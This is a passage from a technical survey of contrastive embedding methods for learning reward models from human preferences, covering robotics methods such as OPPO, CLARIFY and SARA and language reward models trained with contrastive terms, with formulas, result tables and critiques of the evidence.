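Another loss trains a policy to reproduce each recorded trajectory's actions from the current state and the trajectory's embedding. The embedding therefore must keep details of the behaviour even if no label depends on them. After training, the developer gives z* to the policy, which generates the hypothetical ideal behaviour that z* represents, so OPPO never computes a reward.

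Kang and colleagues tested OPPO on nine datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour by simulated robots, with 50,000 labels that a script derived from the true reward. OPPO's scores totalled 717.7. A similar policy totalled 683.0 with a learned Bradley-Terry reward and 714.5 with the true reward. With human labels, OPPO totalled 382.2 on four hopper and walker datasets, against 334.9 for a policy trained on rewards from Preference Transformer, a Bradley-Terry reward model.

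One experiment tested how much of this performance comes from shaping the embedding by letting the preference labels update z* but not the encoder. The embedding space lost its visible structure in eight of the nine datasets, but the total score fell only about 5 per cent, to 679.8. Most of the performance therefore came from finding a good z* in a space that the other losses had shaped.

Kang and colleagues also found that z* was not always close to the embedding of an expert trajectory. In three datasets, the expert trajectory was closer to z* than at least 97 per cent of the recorded trajectories were, but in one walker dataset it was farther away than about 93 per cent of them.

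### Using distance to choose answerable questions

CLARIFY, the method of Mu and colleagues, has no ideal point. Its ambiguity loss is the average distance between segments that annotators could not tell apart, minus the average distance between segments that they could. The quadrilateral loss takes two clear pairs, (z⁺, z⁻) and (y⁺, y⁻), and equals

L_quad = ‖z⁺ − y⁺‖ + ‖z⁻ − y⁻‖ − ‖z⁺ − y⁻‖ − ‖y⁺ − z⁻‖.

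The contrastive loss works on quadrilaterals, each made of the four trajectories in two preference pairs. It pulls the two winners together and the two losers together, and pushes each winner away from the other pair's loser. Any two pairs with a clear preference can form a quadrilateral, so 1,000 such pairs give about 500,000 training examples. As in OPPO, the encoder's embeddings must also allow the recorded actions to be reconstructed.

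CLARIFY uses this embedding space only to help select the pairs that people label, and a separate Bradley-Terry model computes the rewards. CLARIFY sorts past pairs by embedding distance and estimates how often people gave a clear answer at each distance. It then samples new pairs mostly from the distances where clear answers were most common. For example, if people answered clearly 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time at three equally common distances, the formula gives those distances weights of about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Among the sampled pairs, CLARIFY keeps those on which several reward models disagree most.

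Mu and colleagues tested this on seven robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and two locomotion tasks. A scripted annotator skipped a pair if the two segments' true returns differed by less than 50 per cent of an average segment's return, or 70 per cent in a harder condition. CLARIFY had the best average result on all nine tasks in the first condition and on eight in the second, although results often varied widely between runs. The closest comparison is with OPRL, which also picks pairs by disagreement but doesn't use the embedding. On the dial-turning task, the annotator could answer 76 per cent of CLARIFY's questions but only 32 per cent of OPRL's. Reward models tend to disagree about pairs of nearly equal segments, which are also the hardest for people to judge.

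Choosing questions only at the distances with the clearest answers lowered success at dial-turning from 77.5 to 61.3 per cent, probably because the questions became too alike. In a small test with human labels on a walking task, CLARIFY earned an average return of 421 and OPRL 266. The researchers did the labelling themselves and ran each method only three times.

OPPO did badly in the same tests, where it had at most 1,000 labels instead of 50,000. Its success rates were below 1 per cent on three of the Meta-World tasks. Five of its nine results are also identical in the two skipping conditions, including the standard deviations, so they may come from the same runs. Still, Mu and colleagues had a good reason to avoid D4RL, because policies trained offline on its data can often score well with wrong rewards just by staying close to the recorded behaviour.

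### Similarity to the chosen set

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) starts from the problem of wrong preference labels. The Bradley-Terry loss gives a wrong label extra weight when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

Their method, SARA, breaks up the pairs and puts all chosen trajectories in one set and all rejected ones in another. If an annotator called a pair equal, both trajectories go into both sets. Training then repeats four steps:

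1. One transformer turns each trajectory into a vector.
2. SARA splits each set at random into two halves.
3. A second transformer, which can compare the members of a half with one another, turns each half into a single embedding.
4. A contrastive loss pulls the two chosen halves together, pulls the two rejected halves together, and pushes chosen and rejected apart.

If p₁ and p₂ are the embeddings of the chosen halves and n₁ and n₂ those of the rejected halves, the loss with p₁ as anchor is

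−log [ e^(cos(p₁,p₂)/τ) / ( e^(cos(p₁,p₂)/τ) + e^(cos(p₁,n₁)/τ) + e^(cos(p₁,n₂)/τ) ) ].

This is InfoNCE with two negatives and a temperature τ of 0.1. Each half serves as the anchor in turn. After training, SARA embeds the whole chosen set as one fixed vector, p*. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between p* and the embedding of the trajectory so far.

SARA's rewards, like Bradley-Terry's, add up to a single score per trajectory, which rules out cyclic preferences. Rajaram and colleagues nevertheless list as a limitation that SARA, unlike Bradley-Terry, does not guarantee transitive preferences.

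The main tests used six D4RL tasks, with human labels on 100 or 500 pairs per task. The researchers flipped 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels and trained policies on the resulting rewards. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, with a version of it that drops up to 30 per cent of the pairs as suspect, and with DPPO, the method by An and colleagues that trains a policy without a reward model. Averaging the published scores over the six tasks gives:

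| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | With suspect pairs dropped | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

SARA leads Preference Transformer by about one point when few or no labels are flipped and by about ten points when more are. Across all 24 combinations of task and error rate taken together, its advantage over each baseline was statistically significant (p < 0.01). This significance level somewhat overstates the evidence, because the combinations repeat the same six tasks at four error rates.

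Policies trained on the true reward averaged only 76.2, less than those trained on SARA's learned reward, which suggests that policy scores on these tasks are a poor measure of reward quality. On one hopper dataset, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of 0.04 with the true rewards, yet the policy still scored 74.5. Correlation with the true rewards is therefore better evidence of reward quality. SARA's correlations were higher than those of both versions of Preference Transformer in all 24 combinations. Averaged over tasks, they were 0.49 with no flipped labels, 0.37 with 20 per cent flipped and 0.20 with 40 per cent, compared with 0.17, 0.01 and −0.08 for the standard version of Preference Transformer.

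To test whether the sets matter, Rajaram and colleagues trained a contrastive encoder on individual trajectories and put a Bradley-Terry reward on top. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, this scored 64 against SARA's 83 on one hopper dataset and 57 against 76 on one walker dataset, but did about as well as SARA on the two datasets with expert behaviour. The experiment changes both the sets and how the reward is computed, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test splits each set into 16 parts instead of two, which brings training closer to comparing individual trajectories. This lowered the score on a hopper dataset from 84.7 to 76.8, but the test covered only one task, with no added label errors.

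### "Chosen" describes a pair, not a trajectory

There is a serious objection to sorting trajectories in this way, even if every label is correct:

1. A preference label compares two trajectories. It contains no information about how either compares with trajectories in other pairs.
2. A set-based loss treats "chosen" as a property that a trajectory has on its own. It pulls chosen trajectories together and pushes them away from rejected ones, whichever pairs they came from.
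3. Some pairs are better than others overall, so the chosen trajectory of one pair can be worse than the rejected trajectory of another.
4. The loss therefore pulls some bad trajectories towards good ones and away from better ones, and a reward based on similarity to the chosen set can rank them in the wrong order.

The third premise describes a common situation. If we split four trajectories of different quality into two pairs at random, both trajectories in one pair will be better than both in the other a third of the time.

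In a simple example, four trajectories have true values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Annotators compare 2 with 1 and 4 with 3, and correctly choose 2 and 4. The chosen set is then {2, 4} and the rejected set {1, 3}, although 3 is better than 2. One arrangement of the embeddings keeps the true order, with equal spacing. Another puts both chosen trajectories where 4 was and both rejected ones where 1 was. For OPPO and CLARIFY, the example places the embeddings on a line at positions 1 to 4, with OPPO's ideal at 5. For SARA, it uses directions at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, with one trajectory in each half.

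| Loss | True order | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| OPPO, triplet | 0 | 0 |
| CLARIFY, quadrilateral | 0 | −6 |
| SARA, average over anchors | 4.0 | about 0 |

OPPO's loss can be low under either arrangement because it compares distances only within a pair. The other two losses are lower for the clusters. With the clusters, SARA's reward would lead a policy to choose the trajectory worth 2 over the one worth 3.

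The objection applies less to CLARIFY, which uses its embedding only to choose questions and trains a separate Bradley-Terry model on the original pairs. Its theoretical guarantee is more open to the objection, because Mu and colleagues' proof that a flat boundary separates winners from losers assumes that the two groups occupy two convex regions. If winners and losers overlap in quality, there is no reason to expect that assumption to hold.

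### When pooling averages out the errors

Rajaram and colleagues argue that even when some labels are wrong, the set as a whole still contains a reliable pattern. A mislabelled trajectory has little in common with most of the chosen set, so the encoder can learn to give it little weight. In a plot of one hopper dataset, several trajectories labelled "chosen" despite a low true reward do lie far from p*.

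A similar argument partly answers the objection about correct labels. Suppose annotators compare all six pairs of the four trajectories. The trajectory with value 4 wins all its comparisons, the one with value 3 wins two-thirds, the one with value 2 wins one-third, and the one with value 1 wins none. The share of wins now follows the true order, and an encoder that captures this share can recover the order without knowing which trajectory won each comparison.

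Random labelling errors shrink the differences between the shares of wins but keep their order. If annotators flip a fraction e of the labels, a share of wins s becomes e + (1 − 2e)s. With 20 per cent errors, the shares for values 1 to 4 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With 40 per cent, they are 0.40, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.60, a fifth of the original spread. This fits SARA's results, which were steady with up to 20 per cent errors and worse with 40 per cent.

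The most important condition for pooling to work is that the trajectories a given trajectory is compared with must not depend on its quality. In the example with two pairs, good trajectories were compared only with good ones and bad only with bad, so being preferred gave no information about overall quality. More data of the same kind would not help. Developers could easily produce such data by comparing attempts from the same starting position when some positions are much harder than others. Prototypes in language reward models, which average preferred responses to many different prompts, have the same problem.

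There must also be enough similar trajectories to average over. Four of SARA's six tasks had only 100 labelled pairs, so few trajectories can have appeared more than once, and the encoder had to treat similar ones as repeated measurements. Finally, the errors must be close to random. If most annotators prefer a fast hopper that is about to fall, their mistake becomes the common pattern in the chosen set.

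SARA's tests meet the first condition reasonably well, because the datasets' creators sampled pairs from the full range of recorded behaviour. Rajaram and colleagues flipped labels at random but did not test pairs matched by quality, so their results support the reply about wrong labels but do not answer the objection about correct ones. Keeping only clear pairs would help, because if the trajectories in every pair differ by more than half the full range of values, all chosen trajectories lie above the midpoint and all rejected ones below it, and the third premise fails. However, the labels would then not distinguish between trajectories of similar value.

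### Which signal keeps what the next user needs?

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk, and its first user cares only about how high it holds the mug. This user's labels won't depend on how close the mug comes to a laptop. An encoder trained on them can discard that distance without fitting the labels any worse, and a new score head can't recover it when the next user cares about it. OPPO and CLARIFY have some protection because their encoders must also support reconstruction of the actions, but SARA has no reconstruction loss. In the extreme case, called class collapse, all chosen trajectories end up with nearly the same embedding.

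Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, suggested asking people a different question first. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. If these are A and B, and C is the odd one out, the loss is

max( d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α, 0 ) + max( d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α, 0 ),

where d is the squared distance between embeddings and α is a margin. Only afterwards does a Bradley-Terry model learn each user's preferences on top of the frozen embedding. The hope is that people notice a difference in the distance to the laptop even when it doesn't matter to them that day.

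In simulation, Bobu and colleagues gave each method the same number of answers and measured how well the embeddings supported 20 new sets of preferences. With 1,000 answers, similarity judgements beat preference labels in both a small grid world and a robot-arm task. Preference-trained embeddings often did worse than a random, untrained network, apparently because they had learned features that only happened to correlate with the training preferences. Labels from more users didn't reliably help, since each user then contributed fewer. But with only 100 answers in the robot-arm task, embeddings trained on similarity judgements were no better than the random network either.

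The simulation favours similarity judgements because the simulated person compared trajectories on exactly the four features that determined the new preferences. Real people may notice other features or overlook some that matter. In a study where ten people each answered 100 similarity questions, the learned embedding still beat a random one, even for users whose answers were left out of training. The gain was much smaller than in simulation. The experimenters had also told participants which two features to consider, and some found it hard to weigh one against the other.

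*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) introduces CLEA, a method that avoids extra questions by learning from what people do while customising a robot. In the study, 25 people designed signals for a small home robot by browsing menus of up to 100 videos, sounds or head movements. CLEA divides each menu into the behaviours a person tried on the robot and those they ignored, then applies the same kind of loss as SIRL to two behaviours from one group and one from the other. Each exploratory choice took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 for picking a favourite from three options.

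CLEA also treats a choice as a class, but only within one person's menu, where every behaviour had the same competitors. This removes the problem of good and bad pairs, but it means the loss pulls ignored behaviours together even if the person ignored them for unrelated reasons.

The researchers tested the embeddings on rankings by 42 new people. They fitted linear reward models for three types of signal and five embedding dimensions, comparing seven methods, three of which were versions of CLEA. A version of CLEA recovered preferences best in 13 of the 15 cases. The version that also used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, was best in ten cases, and plain CLEA was best in one. People's browsing therefore seems to add useful information to reconstruction, and that information carries over to new people. The baselines were random, pretrained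 or self-supervised embeddings, so the study doesn't show whether embeddings learned from browsing preserve more information than those learned from preference labels or similarity judgements would.

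## Contrastive training inside language reward models

A language model computes a hidden state at every token, so a single response supplies hundreds of embeddings. Its preference data also come in a convenient form, because the chosen and the rejected response usually answer the same prompt. Several groups have used these two facts to add a contrastive term to the ordinary training of a reward model:

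L_total = L_pref + λ · L_con.

L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores, L_con acts on the hidden states, and λ sets the weight of L_con relative to L_pref. The score head takes the same hidden states as input, so changing them also changes the scores. The developer mainly has to choose whether L_con uses the preference label or only spreads the embeddings out.

### Goal-conditioned reward models

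Nath and colleagues use the preference label in their contrastive term, which they took from goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to a given goal. Here the goal is a good finished answer. If the hidden state halfway through a solution resembles the states that good solutions reach later, the solution is probably going well.

For each preference pair, training picks four tokens at random. Two come from the chosen response, one earlier and one later, and their hidden states h_i and h_j form the positive pair. The negative pair consists of a state h_m from anywhere in the chosen response and a state h_n from anywhere in the rejected one. The loss is

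L_con = −log σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) − log(1 − σ(cos(h_m, h_n))).

The paper prints this expression without the minus signs, and minimising it in that form would pull the chosen response towards the rejected one. With the minus signs included, the loss falls when the states within a good answer point in the same direction and the states of the good and bad answers point in different directions. If the positive pair has a cosine of 0.6 and the negative pair 0.2, the two terms are 0.44 and 0.80, and the total is 1.24. Nath and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the weight λ and kept 0.5, which gave the most stable training.

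This loss never compares responses to different prompts, so it doesn't treat "chosen" as a class the way set-based losses for robots do. The direction that separates good responses from bad can also differ from prompt to prompt. The preference loss has to supply a common direction, because all prompts share one score head. Nath and colleagues rely on that direction after training, when they compare partial solutions with the average embedding of the chosen solutions, which they call the goal state.

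### The ceiling on a logistic cosine

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so neither σ(cos) nor 1 − σ(cos) can exceed σ(1) = 0.73. Each half of the loss is therefore at least −log 0.73 = 0.31, and the total is at least 0.63. When both cosines are zero, the total is 1.39.

The floor on the loss does no harm in itself, because training depends on the slope of the loss, not its level. But the narrow range does affect the slope. For a positive pair with cosine c, the slope with respect to c has size 1 − σ(c), which is 0.73 when the vectors point in opposite directions and 0.27 when they are aligned. The worst-placed pair therefore counts only 2.7 times as much as the best-placed one. Nath and colleagues used no temperature. Dividing the cosine by a temperature of 0.1 would raise the maximum of σ to 0.99995 and the ratio to about 22,000, which is probably too high.

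The ceiling also weakens the link to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. As with critiques, if the similarity f were unrestricted, e^f would be a probability ratio, which here measures how much more common a combination of states is among positive pairs than among negative ones. A cosine limits this ratio to between 0.37 and 2.7, so the model cannot represent that a combination is a hundred times more common in good answers. Similarity to the goal state can still rank partial answers, but it is not a calibrated estimate of their chances of reaching that state.

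The loss also behaves oddly when two responses begin with the same sentence. This kind of language model computes each hidden state from the preceding text alone, so the states in the shared opening are identical in both responses. The positive half of the loss pulls those states together while the negative half pushes them apart. In practice this seems to do little harm. When Nath and colleagues took all four tokens from the last tenth of each response, where the answers have usually diverged, performance on the MATH benchmark got worse.

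### Results in mathematics

The mathematical reward models started from a seven-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which solves problems by writing Python. Nath and colleagues paired correct with incorrect solutions to the same problem, which gave 257,584 preference pairs across 12,518 problems. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly picked correct solution scores higher than a randomly picked incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. The training pairs used problems from GSM8K and MATH but none from the other five benchmarks.

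| Benchmark | Preference loss only | Negatives from the rejected response | Negatives from any response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| ASDiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| MAWPS | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| SVAMP | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The contrastive term helped on all seven benchmarks, by up to 0.09. When the negatives were arbitrary responses, possibly to a different problem, the model did worse than one trained without the term on five of the seven. A model can tell solutions to different problems apart by topic, but a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem share most of their content, so the model can separate them only by representing what makes one of them wrong.

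The AUROC test used one solution per problem, so it compared scores across problems, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not train scores to be comparable across problems. Some of the gain could come from better comparability alone. But Nath and colleagues also had each reward model rank 50 solutions to each problem. On MATH, 40.2 per cent of the solutions were correct. The ordinary reward model's top choice was correct 43.8 per cent of the time, and the contrastive model's 51.7 per cent. The improvement therefore also appears when comparing solutions to the same problem, although the ordinary model was barely better than picking at random.

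Filtering the same 50 solutions per problem by similarity to the goal state raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH from 55.6 to 59.6 per cent. The filter removed 65.6 per cent of the solutions and raised the share of correct ones among the rest to 52.0 per cent. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 84.8 to 86.0 per cent. A majority vote among the five solutions with the highest ordinary scores from the same contrastive model reached 59.7 per cent on MATH, so comparing embeddings with a goal state was no more accurate than using the score head, though it does let a developer stop a bad solution early. With the ordinary reward model, the best majority vote among top-scoring solutions reached 56.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from the contrastive training.

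Nath and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy trained on the contrastive reward solved more problems on every benchmark, with an average gain of 1.7 per cent, weighted by benchmark size. On MATH it solved 45.1 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for the policy trained on the ordinary reward and 43.6 per cent before any PPO. DPO came close on GSM8K and MATH but fell behind on the five other benchmarks. Each figure is an average of four runs. The gains are much smaller than those in AUROC, possibly because the solutions in the preference data came from another model, Mixtral, so the reward model never trained on solutions like the policy's own.

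### When an unfinished answer scores like a finished one

The contrastive term trains early hidden states to resemble late ones. Nath and colleagues worry that a partial answer can therefore score highly just because it is likely to end well. Such scores are useful for spotting promising solutions but wrong for tasks like creative writing, where an unfinished piece should get a low score.

Their measurements support the worry. With a linear score head, the correlation between the reward and the similarity to the goal state was 0.98 to 0.99 on partial solutions to GSM8K problems. The head had in effect learned to measure similarity to the average good answer, which also fits the finding that filtering and ranking gave nearly identical results. Replacing the head with a small neural network lowered the correlation to between 0.87 and 0.92, but also slightly lowered AUROC on MATH, from 0.708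 to 0.693. A longer PPO run with the linear head showed no sign that the policy exploited the weakness.

Outside mathematics, this paper's evidence for better scores is a single comparison. On Helpful-Harmless, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies, the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B rose from 68.2 to 70.5 per cent. The test set had about 8,550 pairs, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, but variation between training runs might.

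### SimCSE and SwAV: contrast without the label

A few months earlier, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University had observed in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that ordinary reward models give chosen and rejected responses very similar embeddings. In response, they borrowed two contrastive methods that don't use preference labels. *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with many of the same authors, tested the methods more fully.

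Both methods need two versions of every embedding, which they get from dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal values during training, so the same response gives a slightly different embedding on each pass. SimCSE, a method for sentence embeddings, applies the InfoNCE loss with the two versions as the positive pair and all other responses in the batch as negatives. The negatives for a chosen response therefore include both its rejected counterpart and every other chosen response in the batch. InfoNCE spreads all responses out, and the Bradley-Terry loss determines which direction is better.

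SwAV, originally a method for images, compares examples with K learned reference vectors rather than directly with each other. These vectors are called prototypes, but they are cluster centres and have nothing to do with preferred examples. Each version of an embedding gets a probability distribution over the K centres, based on its dot products with them. The model is then trained to predict the cluster assignment of one version from the other. Responses assigned to the same cluster can stay close together, whereas SimCSE would push them apart.

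### Embedding the difference between two responses

Each method comes in two variants. One applies the contrastive loss to the embeddings of single responses. The other applies it to difference embeddings, which subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's:

d = h(chosen) − h(rejected).

With a linear head w, the difference in scores is w · d, where d is the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The preference loss therefore depends on the pair only through d. Whatever the responses have in common, such as their topic, largely cancels out. With SimCSE, the contrastive term separates preference pairs from one another, so a pair in which the chosen reply is more polite should get a different d from one in which it is more accurate.

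The two papers define the variant slightly differently, which matters in theory. Wang and colleagues include both d and −d for every pair. For two preference pairs whose differences have cosine c, the InfoNCE denominator then contains e^(c/τ) + e^(−c/τ). This sum is smallest at c = 0, so the loss pushes the two differences towards a right angle. Reversing the sign of any d leaves this contrastive loss unchanged, so the preference loss can still place every difference on the positive side of w. For instance, if 16 differences of equal length are mutually perpendicular, some w has a cosine of 0.25 with each of them and ranks all 16 pairs correctly.

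Chen and colleagues include only d, so the denominator contains just e^(c/τ), which keeps shrinking as c falls below zero. On its own, this loss would spread the directions of the differences so evenly that, scaled to length 1, they added up to zero. No linear head could then rank every pair correctly, because if w · d were positive for every pair, the scaled differences could not add up to zero. The preference loss has to prevent this, and it seems to have done so, because accuracy on the training distribution was about the same as without the contrastive term.

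### What the Fudan experiments measured

Chen and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B on Helpful-Harmless and on human comparisons of summaries. They tested them on held-out pairs from both datasets, and on WebGPT and SHP, which they had not used in training. They then trained policies with PPO and compared them on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two chat tests judged by a language model. The table's first four columns of figures give the reward models' accuracy in per cent. The last two give the policies' scores, with the ordinary policy fixed at 50 on Arena-Hard.

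| Added term | Helpful-Harmless | Summaries | WebGPT | SHP | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 73.2 | 60.2 | 52.1 | 5.82 | 50.0 |
| SwAV, single | 74.1 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 6.22 | 54.9 |
| SwAV, difference | 73.6 | 73.1 | 62.1 | 53.5 | 6.11 | 55.3 |
| SimCSE, single | 74.6 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 53.7 | 6.02 | 54.1 |
| SimCSE, difference | 73.8 | 73.4 | 62.1 | 54.3 | 6.53 | 56.8 |

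Accuracy gains were below one point on familiar data and at most 2.6 points on unfamiliar data. On SHP, even the best variant was not far above guessing. Tuning affected accuracy more than the contrastive term did. With SwAV on Helpful-Harmless, accuracy ranged from 72.3 to 74.1 per cent depending on the number of cluster centres, and most settings fell below the ordinary model's 73.7. A dropout rate of 0.3 instead of 0.05 lowered accuracy to 59.9 per cent. The contrastive models also used a batch size of 16, while the ordinary one used 32, so they made twice as many updates per pass through the data.

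The policies improved more clearly than the reward models did. All four contrastive variants beat ordinary PPO on both chat tests, but they also wrote longer answers, which language-model judges tend to favour. Their answers averaged 362 to 395 tokens, compared with 338 for ordinary PPO. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, the policy trained with single-response SimCSE won 66 comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 7. Each of the other three variants tied with the ordinary policy on at least 67 prompts. Single-response SimCSE was therefore the best variant for harmlessness, although it was the weakest of the four on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues had also found it the best overall, in comparisons judged by GPT-4. Together, the two papers give no firm reason to prefer either single embeddings or differences.

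The Fudan group also reports steadier reward curves during PPO. All of these runs omitted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so they provide little evidence about stability in a standard set-up.

Chen and colleagues' ordinary reward model scored 73.7 per cent on Helpful-Harmless, higher than both of Nath and colleagues' models, even though it used an older and slightly smaller language model. The comparison is rough because the held-out pairs differed, but it suggests that better ordinary training could have produced a gain as large as Nath and colleagues' improvement from 68.2 to 70.5 per cent.

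### What a t-SNE plot can show

Both Fudan papers illustrate the problem and its solution with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. The chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily in the plot for the ordinary reward model, and less in the plot with SimCSE.

The overlap is not evidence of a bad reward model, because each label only compares the two responses in a pair, so the chosen and rejected responses need not form separate clusters. Suppose responses about cooking, tax and football lie in distant parts of the space, and within each topic every chosen response sits a small step along w from its rejected partner. The reward model would rank every pair correctly, but a t-SNE plot would show three clusters, each with chosen and rejected points thoroughly mixed.

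t-SNE also does not reliably preserve the distances between clusters, and its plots can change with the settings and random starting point. A plot can show whether a response's nearest neighbours tend to have the same label. This is a reasonable first check, but it does not replace measuring accuracy, which rose by only 0.9 points on Helpful-Harmless while the plot changed visibly.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) provides a more direct check by measuring how much the activations of individual neurons in small reward models differ between the two responses of each pair. The root mean square difference between chosen and rejected responses was 0.0026 for models trained on helpfulness and 0.0082 for those trained on harmlessness. The paper concludes that mostly the same neurons process chosen and rejected responses. These numbers are hard to interpret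 without knowing the typical size of an activation or the difference between two unrelated responses, but they are consistent with the Fudan group's impression that the embeddings are close together.

### Why close pairs learn slowly

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, explain why this closeness is a problem. If Δ = w · d is the difference in scores, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the head's weights has length

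(1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖d‖.

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) measures how wrong the model is about the pair. The other factor is the distance between the two embeddings, which does not depend on that error. If two pairs both have Δ = −1, but the embeddings are 10 apart in the first pair and 1 apart in the second, the updates have lengths 7.3 and 0.73. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper bound on the update size that also grows with the distance. In RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and received the weakest updates. These pairs often consist of a correct solution and a near-copy with one mistake.

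Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent batches and divides it by the pair's own distance. It adds no contrastive term. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category rose from 75.4 to 80.7 per cent, and the average over all categories rose from 72.3 to 73.6. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor, the score rose from 30.1 to 34.2. The gains were about 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.5 points on PPE. Using cosine similarity instead of distance gave a RewardBench average of 71.9, slightly below the average without any correction.

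This analysis may explain the results in mathematics. A contrastive term that pushes chosen and rejected states apart also makes d longer, which would strengthen the preference loss's updates on the pairs that differ in one step. If so, part of the benefit may come from reweighting alone, without changing the geometry. Xie and colleagues had no contrastive loss of this kind among their baselines, so the question is open.

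### Successors since 2025

There are few replications on current reward benchmarks. The most closely related later papers change the loss, the task or both, and none of those described here tests the goal-conditioned loss or the SimCSE and SwAV terms on RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench.

*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes another way to learn from intermediate points in a response when only the whole response has a label. It uses a consistency term instead of a contrastive one and reports higher RewardBench averages than its baselines. When its reward model picked the best of several answers by Llama 3 8B, 48.6 per cent of the picks passed on average, compared with 46.7 per cent for an existing regularised reward model. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses difference embeddings in another way. It looks for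 the main directions among them and turns these into separate reward heads, which it can weight for a new user. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) uses a preference loss to train a small network on the hidden states of a frozen language model, but the loss compares scores and does not change the embeddings.

*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies InfoNCE to the policy instead of the reward model. It trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the policy writes 16 solutions, and a small linear layer turns the average hidden state of each solution into an embedding. The loss uses two correct solutions as the positive pair and the remaining solutions as negatives. A correct solution receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty proportional to its contrastive loss, so an unusual correct solution receives less than a conventional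 one. The penalty cannot exceed 0.5, which keeps the reward for every correct solution above that for an incorrect one. Pooling correct solutions is safer than pooling chosen responses because the program checks each solution on its own.

Adding the contrastive term to four existing training algorithms raised average scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points. About 30 per cent of the gain remained when Cui and colleagues froze the linear layer at its starting values instead of training it. Raising the temperature from 0.02 to 0.2 lowered the average in competition-level mathematics from 43.6 to 42.1, slightly below the 42.3 reached without the contrastive term. Nath and colleagues' loss has an effective temperature of 1, and a lower one would be easy to test.

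Such comparisons need the same model and data throughout. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) retrained several recent robotics reward models with identical encoders and training data. A simple triplet loss outperformed the newer, more complicated objectives, which suggests that much of the progress credited to those objectives came from better data and architectures.

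## Turning an embedding into a preference score

Contrastive training determines where the embeddings lie, but a reward model also needs a readout, a rule that turns embeddings into preference scores. In the table, φ is a trajectory's embedding, and w, p and a are vectors that the developer learns or chooses.

| Readout | Formula | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | r = w · φ | More of certain qualities is always better |
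| Prototype | r = cos(φ, p) / τ | The right mixture of qualities, in any amount |
| Ideal point | r = −‖φ − a‖² | The right amount of each quality |
| Skew-symmetric score | s(A, B) = −s(B, A) | Which of two trajectories wins, even in a cycle |

Most language reward models use a linear head. SARA's p* and the goal state of Nath and colleagues are prototypes, while OPPO's z* is an ideal point. All three approaches score each trajectory separately, so none can represent a cyclic preference. The choice between them matters less with a flexible encoder, because it can learn to store almost any reward in one coordinate that a linear head can read. It matters more when the encoder is frozen or when several users share it.

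### What cosine similarity discards

Suppose the two coordinates of an embedding measure how detailed and how warm a chatbot's reply is. The same vector, (0.6, 0.8), serves as the weight vector, the prototype and the ideal point.

| Reply | Embedding | Linear | Cosine | Ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Balanced | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Overdone | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
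| Slightly dry | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.08 |

Cosine similarity ignores length, so it cannot tell the curt, balanced and overdone replies apart. If length carries overall quality, the score loses it. The linear head keeps length but always favours more of it, and only the ideal point puts the balanced reply first. Expanding the square shows why:

−‖φ − a‖² = 2a · φ − ‖φ‖² − ‖a‖².

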